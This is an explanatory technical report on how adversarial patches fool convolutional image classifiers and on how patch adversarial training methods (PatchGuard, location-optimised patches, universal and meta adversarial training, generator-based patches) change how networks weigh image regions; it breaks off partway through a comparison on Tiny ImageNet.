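# How adversarial training against patches changes the way convolutional networks weigh image regions

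## How a small patch can outweigh the rest of an image

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The patch can be plainly visible, such as a garish sticker on a table, as long as the classifier mislabels the photograph. The classifiers in this report are convolutional neural networks, which for over a decade have been a standard tool for assigning an image one label from a fixed list.

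One defence is patch adversarial training. The developer adds patches to the training images, optimises them against the network's current weights, and keeps the correct labels, so that the network learns to give the right answer with the patch present. When this works, it is not clear what the network has learned. It may draw on more of the scene, limit what any one region can contribute, or only give less weight to things that look like patches. Telling these apart requires knowing why an ordinary network fails, which is in large part because it averages over image regions.

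### From pixels to a class score

Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across the output of the previous layer, and each filter gives a high number where its pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and colours, and filters in the later ones to more complex patterns such as parts of objects. The grid of outputs also shrinks through the network. ResNet-50, a widely studied 50-layer network, reduces a photograph 224 pixels on a side to a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a feature vector, a list of 2,048 numbers that describes some part of the image. The part that can affect a given position is called that position's receptive field.

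Global average pooling takes the mean of the 49 vectors. A linear layer then multiplies this mean vector by one set of weights per class and adds a constant, the bias, to give each class a score, or logit. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference. Write $h_i$ for the feature vector at position $i$, $N$ for the number of positions, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and bias of class $c$. Then the score of the class is

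$$s_c = w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot h_i + b_c .$$

The quantity $w_c \cdot h_i$, called the local logit, is what position $i$ contributes to class $c$ before averaging. For every image, the class score is exactly the mean of the local logits plus the bias. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same identity to draw maps of the regions behind a classification, an early form of attribution map. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, includes the bias in every local logit, which gives the same class score because averaging a constant over 49 positions leaves it unchanged.

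Local logits carry noisy information about what is where. Karjauv took a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 80.3% of the validation images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and recorded the top class at each grid position. Only 33.7% of the positions that overlapped the labelled object had the right class on top, but 94.3% of the images had at least one such position. The network therefore often classifies an image correctly by averaging logits from positions that would mostly be wrong on their own, presumably because their errors scatter over many classes while the correct ones add up.

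In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images from local evidence alone. They altered ResNet-50 so that each position drew on a tile of at most 33 by 33 pixels, and averaged the local logits as before. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of the images. They also found that the older, unmodified VGG-16 showed little interaction between image parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction, so describing ResNet-50 as adding up evidence from separate regions is useful but only approximate.

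### A worked example

For example, a network might score a photograph of a dog on a 7 by 7 grid, ignoring the bias. The class "dog" has a local logit of 8 at the 20 positions the dog fills and 0 at the other 29, so its score is 20 × 8 / 49 = 3.27. An attacker adds a background patch that reaches 4 positions and gives the class "toaster" a local logit of 60 at each. The toaster's score is 4 × 60 / 49 = 4.90.

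The network classifies the image as "toaster", with about five times the probability of "dog" after the softmax, even though the dog fills five times as many positions as the patch and the patch changes none of them. A vote among the positions would have chosen "dog" by 20 to 4. The patch can dominate the mean because a local logit has no upper limit. A "toaster" logit above 40 at each of the patch's 4 positions is enough to outweigh all 20 dog positions.

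If every local logit is capped at 15, the dog's score stays the same, the patch adds only 4 × 15 / 49 = 1.22, and the network classifies the image as a dog. A cap of 15 is also reasonable for a real network. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) clipped the local logits of ResNet-50 to the range from 0 to 15. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, fell from 99.6% to 99.5% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and from 97.0% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. At least on these easy problems, classifying ordinary images correctly hardly depends on very large local logits.

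The example is oversimplified because it treats the patch as affecting only 4 positions, when receptive fields overlap heavily. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch in one corner can in principle alter positions all over the grid. However, each position depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edge. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with two layers of three-cell filters over a row of five cells. The middle cell reaches the output by three routes and each end cell by one, and this imbalance grows exponentially with the number of layers. A patch therefore affects nearby positions strongly and distant ones progressively less, with no clear boundary.

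A cap on each position protects the answer only if the number of affected positions also stays small. If the patch could push 12 positions to the ceiling of 15 instead of 4, it would add 12 × 15 / 49 = 3.67 to the toaster's score, and the toaster would beat the dog again. The patch can also lower the dog's local logits. If it covers 4 of the dog's 20 positions and reduces their logits to zero, the dog's score falls to 2.61.

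### What a patch does to ResNet-50

Xiang and colleagues measured both effects on real networks. They attacked ResNet-50 with a square patch covering 3% of the pixels, on 5,000 random ImageNet validation images and on the full validation sets of ImageNette and CIFAR-10. For each image, they optimised the patch at five random locations, taking 500 small steps at each to raise the network's error, and kept the best result. An attack succeeded if it made the global prediction, the network's usual answer for the whole image, wrong in any way. They also took the top class at each grid position as the local prediction and compared the share of wrong local predictions with and without the patch.

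| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, patched images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong global predictions, patched images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The difference row shows how far a patch's effect spreads. On a 224-pixel image, a patch with 3% of the pixels is a square about 39 pixels wide, which in most placements touches a 2 by 2 block of grid cells. On ImageNet, an extra 24.5% of local predictions are wrong with the patch, or about 12 of the 49 positions, three times as many as the patch touches. This probably undercounts the affected positions, because it leaves out those that were already wrong and changed to a different wrong class.

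ImageNette gives the clearest of the three comparisons because the unattacked network classifies almost every image correctly. With the patch in place, 99.1% of the images were misclassified, even though 43.6% of the local predictions were still correct. The number of corrupted positions can't explain this alone, so the size of the wrong contributions must matter too. Xiang and colleagues plotted the local logits of the attacked images and found extremely large values for the attacker's class. They concluded that ordinary networks have two weaknesses, large receptive fields that let a small patch affect many positions and a plain mean that lets a few huge values decide the result. The attack used only five locations per image, so it was not the strongest possible, but a stronger one could have reduced accuracy only slightly further.

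### One image or any image

The patches in that experiment were image-specific: the attacker optimised each one for a single photograph. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had introduced a different kind, the universal patch, which one optimises once and then uses on most images, usually at varying positions. They wrote $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the image that results from putting patch $p$ on image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The patch they looked for was

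$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big],$$

that is, the patch that makes the target class $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible on average over many images, transformations and locations. The average over images is what makes the patch universal. Hold the image fixed and the same formula describes an image-specific patch.

"Adversarial Patch" describes a test of a printed patch designed to make image classifiers output "toaster." VGG-16 classified a scene with a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was placed beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into the scene as a control, was much less effective than the patch.

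Their explanation was that training images carry one label even when they show several things, so a network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defences, gives much the same explanation. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) found some evidence against the simplest version of it. They made patches that covered 2% of the pixels, stayed off the main object and still produced whatever label they wanted. They then used the network's gradients to find which pixels to change to undo the error, and in many cases the patch did not stand out. It seems that a patch can dominate the score without ranking highly on every measure of importance.

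Brown and colleagues noted that their universal patch had to be considerably larger than a patch that needs to cause an error on only one image at one location. A patch's position also matters a good deal. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ten ready-made universal patches across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in steps of two pixels, with a standard ResNet-50 as the victim. A 50 by 50 pixel patch with the target "electric guitar" changed the answer in at least one position on 94% of the images that the network had got right, compared with 32% at a random position. The 94% needs careful interpretation because it reflects the best of thousands of attempts per image, and a plain grey square moved through the same positions would also cause some errors by covering the object.

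An attacker needs the exact photograph in advance to make an image-specific patch, but can print a universal patch on a sticker without it. A network that withstood every possible image-specific patch of a certain size and position would also withstand universal patches of that size and position, because an image-specific attacker could have chosen any of them for a given image. Training never covers every possible patch, however, so training against one kind may not protect against the other.

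### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses, one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches a permitted set $S$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under that change. Mądry and colleagues had in mind changes spread over the whole image and too faint to notice. For a patch, $S$ permits any pixel values inside a small region and no change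 outside it.

The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient ascent, which many papers call "projected gradient descent" (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel of the patch and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value, and repeats. When the patch is finished, the training algorithm updates the weights using the patched image and its correct label, as with any other training example. Because the patch was made for the old weights, each update leaves it slightly out of date, so the method keeps making new ones.

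If the inner search always found the worst patch, a low loss would guarantee robustness on the training images, but gradient ascent only finds a harmful patch that may not be the worst. Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that this is good enough for their kind of attack, because searches from 100,000 random points around the same image ended at very similar losses. But they worked with small images and faint changes. A patch attacker also chooses where to place the patch, and following the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels does not search over locations. If the search in training is weak, the network may be robust only to the patches that such a search finds.

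### Three ways to keep the right answer

If the training works, the network now outputs "dog" with the patch in place. Three changes to the numbers in the example could produce this result.

The dog's score may have gone up because more of the image contributes to it. If the local logit for "dog" is 8 at 31 positions instead of 20, "dog" scores 5.06, just above the toaster's 4.90. Under this wider-evidence explanation, the network resists patches because it draws on more regions of the scene, but the patch still adds as much to the toaster's score as before. An attacker who raised the toaster's local logits from 60 to 65 would bring its score to 5.31, and the network would again classify the image as a toaster.

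Alternatively, the network may have learned to limit how much any region can add, whatever that region shows, much as the cap of 15 did. We call this limited regional influence. It should work against kinds of patches that were absent from training, provided that the patch can't spread its effect over too many positions. It would probably also lower accuracy on clean images, because a real object that fills only 4 positions is subject to the same limit as a patch.

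The last possibility is pattern rejection, where the network recognises the kinds of pattern that the training patches shared and responds weakly to them. The toaster's local logits might fall from 60 to 5, so the patch would add 0.41. The network could otherwise be unchanged, still relying on the same 20 positions and with no ceiling on its local logits. A patch with a different texture might then reach 60 at each of its 4 positions, and the network would again classify the image as a toaster.

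## Training on patches made for each image

Any of these changes would lower the training loss, so which one a network makes may depend on the patches it trains on. The most direct method gives every training photograph its own patch, optimised against the network's current weights. Gradient ascent optimises the patch's pixels, but its position needs a separate search, which must take little compute because training repeats it many times for thousands of images.

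### Choosing a position with a grey rectangle

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) wanted a defence against attacks that someone could carry out with a sticker on a real object. They modelled these as a rectangular occlusion attack, in which the attacker may put a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with almost any pixels. The attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as a success, so the defender doesn't have to guess which wrong class an attacker would want.

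The most thorough search would optimise a full patch at every position and keep the most harmful one. A 70 by 70 rectangle fits into a 224-pixel photograph at 24,025 positions, so with 30 gradient steps at each, this would take over 700,000 forward and backward passes through the network for a single training image. Wu and colleagues therefore separated the position from the pixels:

1. Put a plain mid-grey rectangle at each point of a coarse grid, run the network once per position and record the loss. They moved the rectangle 5 pixels at a time on photographs of faces and 2 pixels at a time on small pictures of traffic signs.
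2. Fix the rectangle at the position with the highest loss.
3. Optimise the pixels inside it by projected gradient ascent, for example with 30 or 50 steps.

On the face photographs, the first step still needs about 1,000 runs of the network, so they added a shortcut. One forward and one backward pass on the unaltered image give the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel $x_i$. For each candidate rectangle $r$, the algorithm adds up the squared gradients inside it,

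$$G(r) = \sum_{i \in r} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 ,$$

and tries the grey rectangle only at the $C$ positions with the largest sums. They set $C$ to 30 for faces and 10 for signs. A large sum means that slight changes to those pixels would alter the loss a lot. It is only a rough guide, because painting a region grey is not a slight change.

The grey rectangle mostly measures how much the network relies on the pixels it covers, but an optimised patch also adds evidence for a wrong class, so the best place for it may be somewhere else. Li and Ji (2021) raised this objection in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* and trained a generator network to output a patch's pixels and position together for each image. They attacked an ordinary face-recognition network with patches covering 2% of the pixels. The generator's attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for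 the full grey search and 62.3% for the gradient shortcut. At 10% of the pixels, all three succeeded more than 99% of the time. The shortcut therefore loses little compared with the full search, and the choice of search seems to matter mainly for small patches. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the generator also produces the pixels in a different way.

Wu and colleagues started with a network that already worked well and fine-tuned it on attacked images, according to the code page for *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. Fine-tuning a network that recognised ten people's faces took five passes through the training data. They then tested it with universal patches at random positions. The table gives the share of faces each network classified correctly, by the share of the image the patch covered. Both fine-tuned networks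 had trained on 70 by 70 rectangles, which cover about 10% of the image.

| | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned, full grey search | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| Fine-tuned, gradient shortcut | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 31.3% |

The protection extends to patches somewhat larger than those used in training, then falls off. Little can be concluded from the 92.2%, because with 100 by 50 rectangles the order at 20% was reversed, with 81.2% for the full search and 57.5% for the shortcut. The attack was also fairly weak, since the attacker made each universal patch from only 27 photographs and did not choose its position to suit each image.

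### Moving the patch while its pixels change

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, searched for the pixels and the position together. They described a patch by two arrays of the same size as the image $x$: $\delta$, which holds the patch's pixel values, and a mask $m$, which is 1 inside a square and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

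$$\tilde{x} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \delta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. Outside the square this leaves the photograph alone, and inside the square it replaces the photograph with the patch.

Their attack adapts the one in *LaVAN*, but it fits the patch to a single image and accepts any wrong answer. It starts from random pixel values at a random permitted position and then repeats three operations:

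1. Run the network on the patched image and compute the loss.
2. Take one step of projected gradient ascent on the patch's pixels, using only the sign of the gradient, so that every pixel value moves by the same fixed amount.
3. Try shifting the patch, with its new pixels, by 2 pixels up, down, left and right. If any of these shifts raises the loss, make the one that raises it most. Otherwise leave the patch where it is.

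Rao and colleagues call this full location optimisation. A cheaper version tries only one direction, chosen at random, in each iteration.

This method chooses the position using the patch's current appearance instead of a grey stand-in. This addresses Li and Ji's objection, but the search is local. A patch could move 50 pixels in 25 iterations, more than the width of the 32-pixel images in these experiments, but only if each move raises the loss. The patch must also stay off a square at the centre of the image. In the published algorithm, if a patch's best move would touch that square, the patch does not move, even if another direction would also have raised the loss.

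### One training step

The training minimises the sum of two average losses, one on patched images and one on clean images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{m,\,\delta} L\big(\theta,\ (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta,\ y\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \Big\}.$$

In practice, Rao and colleagues put patches on half of each batch of 100 images and updated the weights on the whole batch.

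The weight update treats each patch as a fixed part of the image, even though slightly different weights would have led to a different patch. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum. If the patch is the worst possible one for the current weights, then a small enough step that lowers the loss on that patched image also lowers the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real training, because the search never finds the exact worst case. Rao and colleagues ran 25 iterations from a single starting point, so their patches were probably often well short of the worst.

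The effect of one update is easiest to follow in the example of the dog and the toaster. With the patch in place, "dog" scores 3.27 and "toaster" 4.90. If these are the only two classes, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.16. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, so the loss here is 1.81. Its derivative with respect to a local logit is

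$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial (w_c \cdot h_i)} = \frac{1}{N}\big(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. This comes to −0.017 for "dog" and +0.017 for "toaster", at all 49 positions. Raising the local logit for "dog" by a small amount lowers the loss equally whether the position shows the dog, the background or the patch. Lowering the local logit for "toaster" at the patch by the same amount is worth exactly as much.

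The loss falls whenever the average for the correct class rises relative to the others, even if the patch region still supports the wrong class. It therefore doesn't favour using wider evidence, limiting each region's influence or rejecting the patch's pattern.

However, training can't set local logits one at a time, because it changes weights that all positions and images share. It also makes some changes more easily than others. In the last layer, an update of size $\eta$ changes the toaster's weights by $-\eta\, p_{\text{toaster}}\, \bar{h}$, where $\bar{h}$ is the mean feature vector of the image. If the patch produces very large features, they dominate this mean, so the update mostly lowers the toaster's weights on the features that the patch uses, which is a small step towards pattern rejection. The next patch, made for the new weights, can use other features. If this goes on long enough,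 limiting what any region can add might become the easiest way to keep the loss down, but the network may instead learn only to reject whatever a 25-step search tends to find.

Clean images count equally in the objective but usually change the network's weights less. In the example, "dog" has a probability of 0.96 without the patch, and the derivatives are about 23 times smaller than with it. Clean images have a large effect only when an update has started to worsen the network's predictions on them.

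### Random pixels, fixed corners and moving patches

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer relative of ResNet-50, from scratch on two datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and never covered the central 10 by 10 pixels. They trained one network with each placement rule. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network and an "occlusion" network, which was trained on images with patches of random pixel values at random positions.

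They compared the networks by robust test error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either unaltered or under attack. The test attack used full location optimisation and was much stronger than the training attack, with 33 starts per image and 100 or 1,000 iterations per start. An image counted as an error if the attack succeeded from any start.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
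|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Random pixels, random position | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Optimised pixels, fixed position | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimised pixels, random position | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimised pixels, one random direction tried per iteration | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Optimised pixels, full location optimisation | 45.1% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, training on patches with random pixels gave almost no protection against optimised patches. It does help with ordinary occlusion: *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) describes filling a random rectangle in each training image with random values, and networks trained this way lose accuracy more slowly as occlusion increases. A network that copes with missing pixels can therefore still fail against an optimised patch, presumably because random pixels hide part of the image without producing huge local logits for a wrong class. This is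 evidence against the idea that learning to manage without part of the scene is enough, but only weak evidence, because the centre of every image stayed visible. On the traffic signs, random pixels reduced the error by 19 points, while optimised pixels at random positions reduced it by 82.

Training with the patch always near the top left corner taught the networks little about the rest of the image. On CIFAR-10, the strong attack obscures this, because the fixed-position network failed on 63.4% of the images even with the patch in its usual corner. Under a shorter attack, with 50 iterations from each of 3 starts, its error was 12.7% with the patch in that corner and 48.4% when the patch could move. For the network trained with patches at random positions, the errors were 13.2% and 25.7%.

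This is somewhat surprising, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. If the fixed-position network had learned a general cap on local logits, the cap should have worked wherever the patch was. More likely it learned a narrower response, such as one to strange textures near a corner. It can locate corners because convolutional layers usually pad the edges of the image with zeros. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, similarly warns that a limited range of positions and shapes may leave a network robust only to the patches used in training.

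The traffic signs show a larger gap, with an error of 3.0% when the patch stayed in the familiar corner and 93.9% when it could move. But the ordinary network's error with a patch in that corner was only 12.5%, so training on such patches gave the network little protection to carry over to other positions. Rao and colleagues suggest that position may matter more than content on this set, since random pixels at varying positions worked better than optimised pixels in one corner.

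Letting the patch move during training reduced the error further, but not consistently. On CIFAR-10, full location optimisation reduced it from 63.3% to 45.1%, while trying one random direction per iteration made almost no difference. On GTSRB, the random-direction method did just as well as the full search. With about 1,000 test images and one network per rule, gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a difference, but the 18-point drop on CIFAR-10 is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, because the full search uses five times as many forward passes.

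Moving the patch helped a lot in training but added little to the test attack. Against the network trained at random positions, it raised the error only from 60.9% to 63.3%. The number of starts is a likely reason for the difference. The test attack's 33 random starts already cover much of the permitted area, whereas a training patch has only one start and may land somewhere harmless unless it can move.

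Training at random positions may also protect less well on other images and networks. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) applied Rao and colleagues' code to VGG-16 in *Robustness Out of the Box*. Attacks that chose both position and texture still succeeded on about 75% to 80% of the object photographs that the network had classified correctly.

### The untested centre

Rao and colleagues kept patches off the centre of the image so that they wouldn't hide the object. In a picture 32 pixels wide, an 8 by 8 patch can cover most of what identifies a bird, and then "bird" is no longer clearly the right answer. They found that accuracy dropped significantly when patches were allowed in the centre, for example in the occlusion network.

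The central square has only about 10% of the pixels, but the rule excludes every patch position that overlaps it. For an 8 by 8 patch, that is 289 of the 625 positions where the patch fits into the image. The robust test errors in the table therefore cover only the remaining 336 positions, a little over half.

The excluded positions are probably among the more dangerous ones. When Kimhi and colleagues mapped the effect of a ready-made patch across ImageNet photographs, most of the positions where it was most effective lay on the object, although much of the object was no more vulnerable than other places. Placing the patch where a separate network gave its highest confidence for an object raised the patch's success rate against a standard ResNet-50 from 39% at random positions to 46%. A patch on the object also hides evidence for the correct class, but a patch in Rao and colleagues' border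 can do this only when the object extends beyond the centre.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, allowed the rectangle anywhere. In their examples it often landed on the eyes or upper lip, which they note makes the face harder to recognise even for a person. Errors under such an attack are harder to interpret because some may come from missing information that no training could replace.

Because the centre is always clean, a network could also lower its loss by relying more on the middle of the image and less on the border, where all the patches are. It would then do well in Rao and colleagues' tests while using less of the scene than before, and nothing would limit how much a patch in the middle could affect its output. Testing the same trained networks with patches over the centre, and with plain grey squares there to measure the effect of hiding the object, would show how much of their robustness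 depends on a clean centre.

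## Training on patches that work across many images

Wu et al. and Rao et al. made each training patch for a single photograph, whereas an attacker with a printed sticker needs a universal patch, one that works across many images. A developer can train against universal patches directly, but they take far more computation to make, and every weight update changes which patch is most harmful.

### Why the search is harder

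Let $A(p, x, l)$ again stand for image $x$ with patch $p$ at location $l$. Image-specific training tries to keep down the loss

$$\rho_{\text{img}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{p,\,l} L(\theta, A(p,x,l), y)\Big],$$

while a defence against universal patches should keep down

$$\rho_{\text{uni}}(\theta) = \max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,l}\big[L(\theta, A(p,x,l), y)\big].$$

In the first formula, each image has its own patch, and one forward and one backward pass give the exact gradient for that patch. In the second, the gradient is an average over all images and positions, so the attacker has to estimate it from many samples. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training*, tested their networks with universal patches that each took 2,500 gradient steps on batches of 64 images, or 160,000 image passes. Their training batches held 128 images, so making a patch of that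 quality before every weight update would have multiplied the computation needed for training by more than 1,000.

Some early defences avoided this by making a set of universal patterns in advance or renewing the set only occasionally. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) reports that these defences improved robustness only slightly, probably because the networks overfitted to patterns that stayed the same while the weights changed.

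Mummadi, Brox and Metzen also proved that $\rho_{\text{uni}} \le \rho_{\text{img}}$. The inequality holds because an image-specific attacker can use the best universal patch on every image. Image-specific training therefore lowers an upper bound on the universal loss, but only if its search comes close to the worst patch for each image. It is also stricter than a defence against stickers requires, since a network could withstand every universal patch and still fail against patches made for single images.

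### One patch for all of training, or one per group

The solution that needs the least computation is to keep a single patch and update it together with the network. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) developed this method for universal perturbations, which are faint patterns added to whole images. For each batch, the algorithm updates the weights once on the altered images, then takes one signed-gradient step on the perturbation, using the average gradient over the batch, with no inner loop. One weight update changes the network only a little, so a perturbation that was strong against the old weights should need only a small correction. On CIFAR-10, where the perturbation could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, an ordinary network classified 9.2% of the attacked images correctly, and a network trained this way classified 91.8% correctly.

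Mummadi and colleagues doubted that one slowly changing perturbation could keep up with the weights. In their method, shared adversarial training, the algorithm makes new perturbations for every batch but requires each to work on only a few images. It splits a batch of $d$ images into groups of $s$ and optimises one perturbation per group. With $s = 1$ this is image-specific training. Larger groups bring the loss closer to the universal loss from above:

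$$\rho_{\text{img}} = \rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho^{(d)} \ge \rho_{\text{uni}} .$$

A gradient step takes about the same amount of computation for any group size, because every image still needs one forward and one backward pass. However, each patch starts from random values, and the search has only a few steps to make it work on the whole group.

Both methods cap the attacker's loss, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. A perturbation that reduces the probability of the correct class to one in a million on a single image produces a loss of 13.8, which is more than the total of 12.9 from reducing it to 0.2 on eight images. Without a cap, the search for a perturbation may therefore concentrate on a few images and leave the rest correctly classified. Mummadi and colleagues set the cap at $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, so pushing the probability of the correct class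 below 0.2 doesn't increase the loss any further.

### A pool of a thousand patches

Meta adversarial training keeps the idea of carrying patches over from one batch to the next, but it stores many of them. For their experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, Metzen and colleagues kept a pool of 1,000 patches. Each stored patch has a target class, which the algorithm assigns in rotation, so five patches aim at every class. Each also has its own step size, drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Both stay fixed throughout training. For every training image, the algorithm does the following:

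1. Draw five stored patches at random, put each on the image at a random position, and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Starting from this stored patch, take five signed-gradient steps on this one image, without moving the patch.
3. Update the network's weights on the patched image with its correct label.
4. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the patch that the five steps produced.

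The signed-gradient update in the second step is

$$p^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big[p^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_p L(\theta, A(p^{(k)}, x, l), y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns pixel values to the permitted range. This is the untargeted form. For a patch with a target class, the target replaces the correct label $y$ and the step goes the other way, so that the target becomes more probable.

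The fourth step comes from REPTILE, a meta-learning algorithm that looks for starting points from which a few gradient steps solve many related problems. Its original use was to find initial weights for neural networks. Here the starting point is the stored patch $\bar p$, and the update is

$$\bar p \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\bar p + \sigma\, p^{(5)},$$

with $\sigma = 0.25$. The five steps adapt the patch to one image at one position, and much of that change would be useless elsewhere. Moving only a quarter of the way means that a stored patch mostly accumulates the changes that many images have in common. With a step size of 0.01, for instance, a pixel can change by up to 0.05 during the five steps, but by at most 0.0125 in the stored patch.

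Shafahi and colleagues' method is the special case with one patch, one step and $\sigma = 1$. The fixed targets and step sizes are meant to keep the pool varied. If all 1,000 patches had the same target and step size, many would probably exploit the same weakness, and the pool would provide little more variety than a single patch.

### Generating patches with a second network

A second network can also produce the patches. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) uses a generator $G$ that takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and a target class $c$ and outputs a 64 by 64 pixel patch. Its five layers enlarge a small grid into an image. Changing $z$ gives a different patch for the same class, and each new patch needs only one pass through the generator instead of a long optimisation. The algorithm then crops the patch with a circular mask, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales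 it to between 1% and 25% of the image and places it anywhere in the image.

The generator's loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's answer and the target class, so it improves by making patches that succeed on average. With $\tilde{x}$ for the image that carries the generated patch and $L$ for the cross-entropy, the classifier's loss has three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) + L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, w, c)\,\big].$$

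The first term rewards the correct answer $y$ with the patch in place, and the second rewards it on the clean image. The third rewards the correct answer on $w$, a real image of the class that the patch imitates. Without this term, a network under attack from "wallaby" patches could lower its loss by hardly ever answering "wallaby", even for real wallabies. Gittings and colleagues gave the third term a weight of $\lambda = 2$. It may also have improved recognition of the imitated classes, since the defended VGG-19 recognised clean images from ten attack classes considerably more often than before.

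They started with classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and kept them frozen while the generator trained for 500 epochs, by which time about 80% of its attacks succeeded. They then updated the classifier and generator in turn on every batch, with a learning rate for the classifier 5,000 times smaller than the generator's. The generator's success rate soon fell. Its newer patches also gradually became less effective against the original classifier, so both networks had moved away from that classifier's weaknesses. A low success rate is only weak evidence of robustness, because a different search might still find harmful patches.

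Later methods also generate the patch's position. Li and Ji argued that training on patches at preset or random positions gives too little protection, and trained classifiers against the generator from their attack experiments. They tested this training on faces, traffic signs and ImageNet, and reported better robustness than with competing methods. The generator produces a patch for each image without a long search, so the training doesn't rely on a single patch that works on every image.

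*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) introduces DOPatch, a method that learns a probability distribution with several peaks over harmful patch positions, instead of a single best position. The paper also uses this distribution for adversarial training and tests the method on face and image recognition. It reports that harmful positions were distributed similarly across models. If that also holds between successive versions of one network, a distribution over positions should go out of date more slowly than a patch's pixels.

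### The comparison on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues compared most of these training methods, though not Vax-a-Net, against universal patches of 24 by 24 pixels, about 14% of the image. The patches could cover almost any part of the image, including the centre. They adapted the methods designed for faint perturbations to also train on patches, and trained five networks with each method.

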